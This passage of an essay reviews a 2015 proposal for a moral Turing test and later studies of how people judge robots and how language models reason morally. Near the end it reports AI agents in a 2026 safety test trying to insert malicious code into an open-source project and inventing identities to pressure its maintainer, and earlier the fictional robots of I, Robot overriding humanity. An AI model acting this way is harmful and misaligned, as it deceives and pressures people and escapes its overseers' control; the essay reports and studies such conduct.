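Gerdes and Øhrstrøm concede in their closing remarks that this limitation may not disqualify a machine from passing the test, because humans have to revise their moral reasoning when they apply it to real life, as a formal system's designers do. But if human principles also lead to unacceptable results, it is unclear in what sense human ethics is superior.

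The most promising answer is that a machine with fixed rules could reach an unacceptable conclusion and fail to recognize it, because it has no standard apart from the rules for judging its conclusions. People who see that their principles lead to an unacceptable conclusion can change the principles, and Spooner does something like this. Programmers could add a procedure for revising the rules, but that procedure might itself approve a bad revision or block a good one. People have made both mistakes too. The argument is therefore a good reason to let people overrule the machine, but a weaker reason to think that no machine could be capable of human ethics.

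### Would people save the girl?

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm assert without evidence that humans would have saved the girl despite her poor chances. The closest evidence comes from surveys about scarce medical treatment. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked 763 British adults which of two hypothetical Covid patients should get the only ventilator. Large majorities chose the patient with the better chance of survival unless the difference was tiny. In one pair, the chances were 40% and 10%, almost the same as in the film.

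But the same survey offers some support for Spooner's view. When two patients had equal chances but clearly different ages, between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger one. The patients in those questions were all over 50, and Wilkinson and colleagues never asked respondents to choose between a younger patient and one with better odds.

Other surveys also didn't require respondents to weigh concern for children against the odds of survival. In the German survey *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?* (2011), 72.5% of respondents agreed with giving children preference over everyone else. Participants in *Valuing child and adolescent health* (2021) were more divided. Many would put a child first if they had to choose, but some thought an adult's death could do more harm to a family, and others wanted equal treatment for everyone. Respondents to *The Intensive Care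 Lifeboat* (2016), who had to choose between critically ill newborns, consistently favoured those more likely to survive. Evidently, many people share Spooner's concern for children and many share the robot's concern for the odds.

### Do people want robots to choose as humans do?

Even people who would save the girl themselves might want a robot to save Spooner. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read that a runaway train in a mine would kill four miners unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. The agent who could divert it was either a human or a robot, and participants judged whether its choice was permissible or wrong and how much blame it deserved.

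Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one miner to save the others, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it did not. According to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), they blamed the human considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for diverting it.

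Later experiments confirmed the difference in blame more clearly than the difference in norms. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the mine story with 503 people in Japan, where an earlier study had not found the pattern, and then ran a variant in Japan and the United States at the same time. In both countries, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. Of the participants who read about a robot in the first Japanese experiment, 16.3% refused to treat it as a proper target of blame, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies.

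In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three experiments on a military dilemma and found that people applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans but blamed them to different degrees. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a set of more than 80 experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

All this may not favour Spooner's robot, which went for the better expected outcome, because the mine differs from the river in an important way. In the mine, the robot can either divert the train, which kills someone who was safe, or do nothing. People may simply dislike a robot that does nothing, and Spooner's robot did not have that option.

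Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) tested a case closer to Spooner's accident, which opens their article *Innocence over utilitarianism*. They report eight experiments with 3,752 participants. In the basic story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the fisherman or the pair. In the first experiment, with 216 people, a robot that saved the fisherman scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of moral approval than a robot that saved the pair. For a human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

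In a later experiment, everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty. Participants preferred the lifeguard to save two people instead of one, and they judged a robot that saved only one more harshly than a human who did the same. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people do not always want robots to save the most lives, but hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation. Spooner's robot would face more anger than a human lifeguard who made the same choice if that norm is to protect children, but it did what people wanted if the norm is to go where the odds are better.

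In the comparative test, a judge who does not know which agent is the machine has to apply the same standard to both. People who meet the robot in real life will know it is a robot and may apply a different standard. A robot could therefore match the human in the test and still do things that the public would accept only from a human.

### Learning whom to trust

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take a further example from the end of *I, Robot*, where the robots decide that the only way to protect people is to protect them from themselves, and turn against humanity. This is better evidence of an unacceptable consequence than the accident, because the robots' reasoning clearly comes from the First Law's ban on letting people come to harm, and hardly anyone would defend the result. In Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's reading, the robots have destroyed the trust between themselves and people, and have replaced human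 autonomy, which includes the capacity to fail, with paternalism.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's remedy is to add "trust-related components" to Prior's logic so that a system can learn from experience, but they do not explain how these would work. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe moral learning more concretely. People adjust their norms by noticing what others expect and punish, and how reliably others conform. A robot could do the same, and could treat blame as a reason to choose differently next time.

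After Spooner's outburst, such a robot might give children more weight. But if it had saved the girl and Spooner's grandmother had blamed it for his death, it would have learned the opposite lesson. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm recognise this difficulty and say the crucial problem is to detect "the persons that the system ought to trust". To recognise a good moral teacher, the robot would already need some of the judgment it is supposed to learn. Its designers could choose the teachers, but the robot would then pick up those teachers' faults. If it learned from everybody, it would also learn from people who lie to it.

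The remedy also reverses the direction of trust in Løgstrup's ethics. He places the demand on the person who *is trusted*, but this component would decide whom the robot trusts. A robot might choose excellent teachers and still treat the people who depend on it as numbers in a calculation. Malle and Scheutz doubt that it would need to feel anything for those people. They argue that if a robot reduced others' pain by carefully considering their emotional states, few people would insist that it was not acting morally. That may be enough for a useful robot, but Løgstrup's demand also concerns the spirit in which one person helps another.

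Gerdes returned to the problem in a 2016 talk, *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, where she discussed whether an "as if" version of phronesis, Aristotle's practical wisdom, could help designers build a virtuous robot. She understood this version as awareness of the situation. She thought such a robot might eventually appear but would not count as an ethical agent, because phronesis is "presumably not computationally tractable". But if the imitation never went wrong, computation could produce everything that practical wisdom does, and Gerdes would need to base her objection on the robot's lack of inner states instead.

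## Have critics and later tests of AI borne the paper out?

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would let designers rely on a machine's conduct, but they would not call the machine a full ethical agent for passing a test. Some other philosophers think this gives the test too little credit, while others think it gives the test too much.

### Is passing enough?

Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, argued that people should hold a robot morally responsible for its actions if it passes a moral Turing test. We decide whether a human is a moral agent by looking at what they do and the reasons they give, to find out whether they understood the situation. Johansson would judge robots the same way. Searle would object that the robot only manipulates symbols, but she replies that nobody can tell who really understands and who only manipulates symbols. She supports this with two imagined cases,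 a human mind transferred into a computer and aliens who are actually robots. If people had praised and blamed the aliens for years, it would be odd to stop on learning what they were made of.

The two cases show that what an agent is made of should not settle the matter. But a robot that engineers have trained to pass the test differs from both, because the transferred mind had a human life before the transfer and nobody built the aliens to impress a human judge. Stahl also lists, among the traditional arguments against giving machines a moral status, the practical worry that people may use it as an excuse to evade their own responsibility. The care robot's manufacturer, for example, might escape blame for the wrong dose if the robot is held responsible.

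Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, makes a smaller claim. He defends the test as a good *sufficiency* test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally, so passing is enough to show that it does, but failing proves nothing. If a machine reveals itself by returning every lost wallet, Bohn need not conclude anything from its failure. His defense does not help with a machine that passes because it is skilled at the test rather than because it acts morally.

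Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, objected to Bohn's defence in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn answered her in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Proudfoot rejects the common view that Turing was a behaviourist about intelligence. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", and she takes him to mean that whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. If she is right about Turing, defenders of a purely behavioural test of morality cannot appeal to his authority, though the test might still be a good one.

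In a 2004 paper, Stahl takes the opposite position. He defines information as data with meaning, and argues computers have only the data. Any real situation has a virtually infinite number of aspects, so an agent has to pick out the ones that matter, and it can do so only if it already grasps what things mean. A crown, for example, is useful only to someone who knows what crowns are for. Stahl thinks this understanding requires, among other things, a physical existence in the world. He concludes that computers "in their current form" cannot reflect morality except in the most basic sense.

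Stahl's argument is easier to check than Searle's, because it implies that a computer should pick out the wrong facts and run into trouble during the test itself, while Searle's Chinese room could give perfect answers forever. The problem Stahl describes is close to the frame problem, which Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept as a limit on their own system. When Stahl wrote, no computer could discuss morality well enough to check his argument.

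### Inspecting the machine instead

The most direct criticism of the 2015 paper came a year later, from Arnold and Scheutz. They complained that researchers kept using the moral Turing test as a reference point although nobody had developed one in detail, and they named Gerdes and Øhrstrøm as an example. They object mainly to the test's reliance on imitation, because a machine that passes by making a judge believe it is human has deceived the judge, and deception is poor evidence of moral agency.

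They also point out that the reasons a machine gives may have nothing to do with how it acts. It could tell the judge that it values honesty and then lie to a patient. Comparing actions, as the comparative test does, does not help much, because a judge who sees only what each agent did cannot tell a well-reasoned choice from a lucky one. And a machine that aims to match people may do worse than it could. A robot that could watch every bed on a ward at once would waste that ability if it copied a nurse who looks in once an hour.

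The complaint about deception mostly does not apply to the comparative test, since a machine can be judged no less moral than a human without posing as one. The complaint is also weaker if the aim is only to find out whether a machine behaves in line with human values, not whether it is a moral agent. The complaint about hidden reasoning is harder to answer, because Gerdes and Øhrstrøm want a machine that reasons morally, but the test they recommend cannot show whether it does.

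Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers should represent the machine's norms explicitly, make its decision process transparent, and ensure that this process reliably predicts what the machine will do. An inspector could then read a care robot's rules on medication before the robot is used with patients.

This suits the logic in the 2015 paper very well. If a designer adopts the Hintikka principle, an inspector can work out in a few lines that the robot will count every unavoidable event as obligatory. A judge who reads descriptions of the robot's actions might never notice. So Gerdes and Øhrstrøm proposed a kind of machine that can be verified, but their test doesn't make use of this. Arnold and Scheutz describe them as exploring a hybrid of programmed and learned morality, but the 2015 paper sets the hybrid aside as futuristic and works top-down, so the two pairs are closer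 than that description suggests.

Verification can show that a machine follows its norms, but people still have to decide whether those norms are good, and the machine may not know enough to apply them. Briggs's soda-can robot, for example, would pass an inspection of its rule and still knock the tower down. It is also hard to see how anyone could verify a large neural network this way, because its norms, if it has any, are spread across billions of parameters.

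### GPT-4 takes the test

For several years, philosophers only argued about the test. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) came closer to an experiment. It cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm for their "as if" perspective and describes a fictional healthcare robot, Aimer, which lives with Minho, a boy with bad teeth. Minho asks for sweets, and Aimer brings them. His family press Aimer's "dislike" button, and the next day Aimer refuses. It also refuses to take sweets from the girl next door. The researchers asked 422 pupils at three primary schools in Seoul what they would do in Aimer's place, and why. A future robot would pass if its answers resembled the children's.

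No robot took part in the study. These ten-year-olds are also an odd standard for a healthcare robot, since Gerdes and Øhrstrøm wanted a machine more reliable than an adult. The study placed the children between the first and second of its three stages of moral development: obeying orders, responding to reward and punishment, and following social norms.

Aharoni and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of a language model. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Some acts were crimes, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best human answer for each act with the first answer from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A representative sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers in each pair. They were not told that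 a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed.

Participants rated GPT-4's answers better overall, and as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair. They also agreed with them more, but saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 10 means always choosing GPT-4. A typical participant therefore chose GPT-4's answer only one or two more times than the student's.

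The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. GPT-4 failed this part, because 80.1% of participants picked out its answer more than half the time. On individual pairs, between 58% and 82% of participants were right.

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. This looks like an actual case of the wallet problem, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. Participants may also have recognized it by the length and wording of those answers. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants mentioned length as a difference, with the same share mentioning word choice. The researchers had not told GPT-4 to imitate a person, and it might have been much harder to identify if they had.

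This result partly supports Gerdes and Øhrstrøm. It shows that a comparative test can be run and that a machine can pass one, which was far from obvious in 2015. But participants judged only short explanations of mostly easy verdicts, such as that armed robbery is wrong, and they couldn't converse with the machine or see it act. The study therefore tested moral talk, which Thomas and Hussain had already criticised as beside the point, while Gerdes and Øhrstrøm wanted a test of action. GPT-4 also did no better than the students on compassion, so it didn't meet Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's stricter wording, "unfailingly more moral".

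The result counts more heavily against Stahl. GPT-4 has no body and no lived experience, but it identified what mattered in these cases well enough to satisfy most readers. Either it had learned something about meaning from text alone, or a machine can do this task well without grasping meaning.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) take the second possibility seriously. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right moral reasons. A model may copy the form of moral reasoning without the understanding behind it, which they call the facsimile problem. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm raised the same doubt with Searle's room, but they thought performance was the only evidence anyone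 had. Haas and colleagues think better tests could distinguish competence from performance.

Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet, how to test for moral competence. Language models have already been trained on the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so testers need new cases and should vary the details of each. For example, lying to one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference, and a competent model's answers should reflect this. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

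This improves on asking judges which answer they prefer, but it is still a test of behaviour. A model that passed every such variation would respond to moral reasons in the sense that its answers would change when, and only when, the reasons did. Johansson thought nobody could settle whether it would also understand them.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) showed that how well language models compare with people on moral questions depends heavily on the cases used. They compared six models with ordinary people, first on 12 moral vignettes from earlier research. About 590 assessors judged pairs of responses on five skills, including whether the response identified the morally relevant features and whether it noticed missing information. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any skill, and four did better at identifying the morally relevant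 features.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with the morally loaded words taken out and irrelevant details left in. A word like "stealing" already points out a morally relevant feature, so without such words the models had to do more of the identifying themselves. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay responses at spotting the relevant features. Stahl would expect a machine to fail at this task, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expected a formal system to have trouble with it.

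The drop is real but smaller than it sounds. By the study's estimates, the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would still win about 41% of its comparisons with lay people on this skill. The other three models did about as well as people. The assessors rated responses by professional philosophers no higher than those by lay people. Philosophers may be no better at spotting what matters, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise that they were. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about today's systems, but the lesson about how to write test cases remains more useful.

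### Is the pessimism overstated?

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that sceptics go too far. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Leading models had met only about 60–75% of the philosophers' criteria in free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar objected that the philosophers had never written such answers, and asked the models to write checklists too.

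On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' lists. The models also added many points the philosophers had left out. Another model checked the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's own instructions and found 44% of them too specific. After models rewrote the overly specific ones, the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

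So the low scores were partly an artefact of the benchmark. But Zhu and Lazar's figures also need some care, because a language model judged whether the lists matched, and broader criteria are easier to meet. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations, so the task may not be very demanding. Of the models' 5,748 additional points, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as giving a balanced account of the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count all of these as moral considerations.

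More importantly, someone can list every relevant consideration and still decide badly, as a doctor might when choosing who should get the last ventilator. MoReBench also uses carefully written dilemmas, and Kilov and colleagues found that models did well on dilemmas of that kind. The two studies are compatible, since models are good at saying what matters in a tidy case, but in 2025 some were worse than people at finding it in a messy one. Zhu and Lazar say that their results leave open whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

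In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested the decisions of nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals escape. The researchers wrote each story in five different wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. In these versions they did not say which choice was right. They asked whether a model's choices held steady when only the wording changed, moved consistently in one direction as the stakes rose, and came out the same way on repeated runs. In further versions, everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option, and the researchers checked whether the model took it.

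No model managed all of this across the three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents lack the coherence needed to align with any set of values. That may be too sweeping, since both choices were defensible by design and they did not test how consistent people would be. Still, a person who let chemicals into a river because of how a report was worded could hardly claim to be acting on principle.

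Other tests in 2026 found conduct worse than inconsistency. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute found this during routine testing of agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI.

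The case supports Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's preference for judging actions instead of talk, because the institute learned of the problem from what the agents did. A judge who had only discussed hacking with them might have missed it.

### The top-down choice in hindsight

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm favored explicit logic, but so far machine ethics has advanced mostly by other means. Zhu and Lazar recall that, until recently, many researchers thought a machine could acquire moral understanding only if programmers wrote a moral theory into it, or if it learned values from people's choices or by some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of text and then adjusted them with instructions and human feedback. This produced a fair amount of moral reasoning without anyone defining an operator for obligation. But the 2015 paper's remark about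 "grown up" guidance for learning machines has held up well, since human feedback is a form of it.

Learned systems are good at picking out relevant details that no programmer anticipated, which is where the logic was weakest. A language model that reads the story of the blocked gutters, for example, might well mention the old father and his ladder.

A theorem prover that starts from the same premises reaches the same conclusion every time, and an inspector can follow each step. Nobody can yet say the same of the agents in the chemical plant. Logic alone would not fix this, because something has to turn the report of a leak into premises, and if a language model does that, a change of wording could still change the result. But someone could at least read and correct the premises before the machine acted. Such a machine would be a hybrid of learning and logic rather than learning and virtue,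 and it no longer looks as futuristic as hybrids did to Gerdes and Øhrstrøm in 2015.
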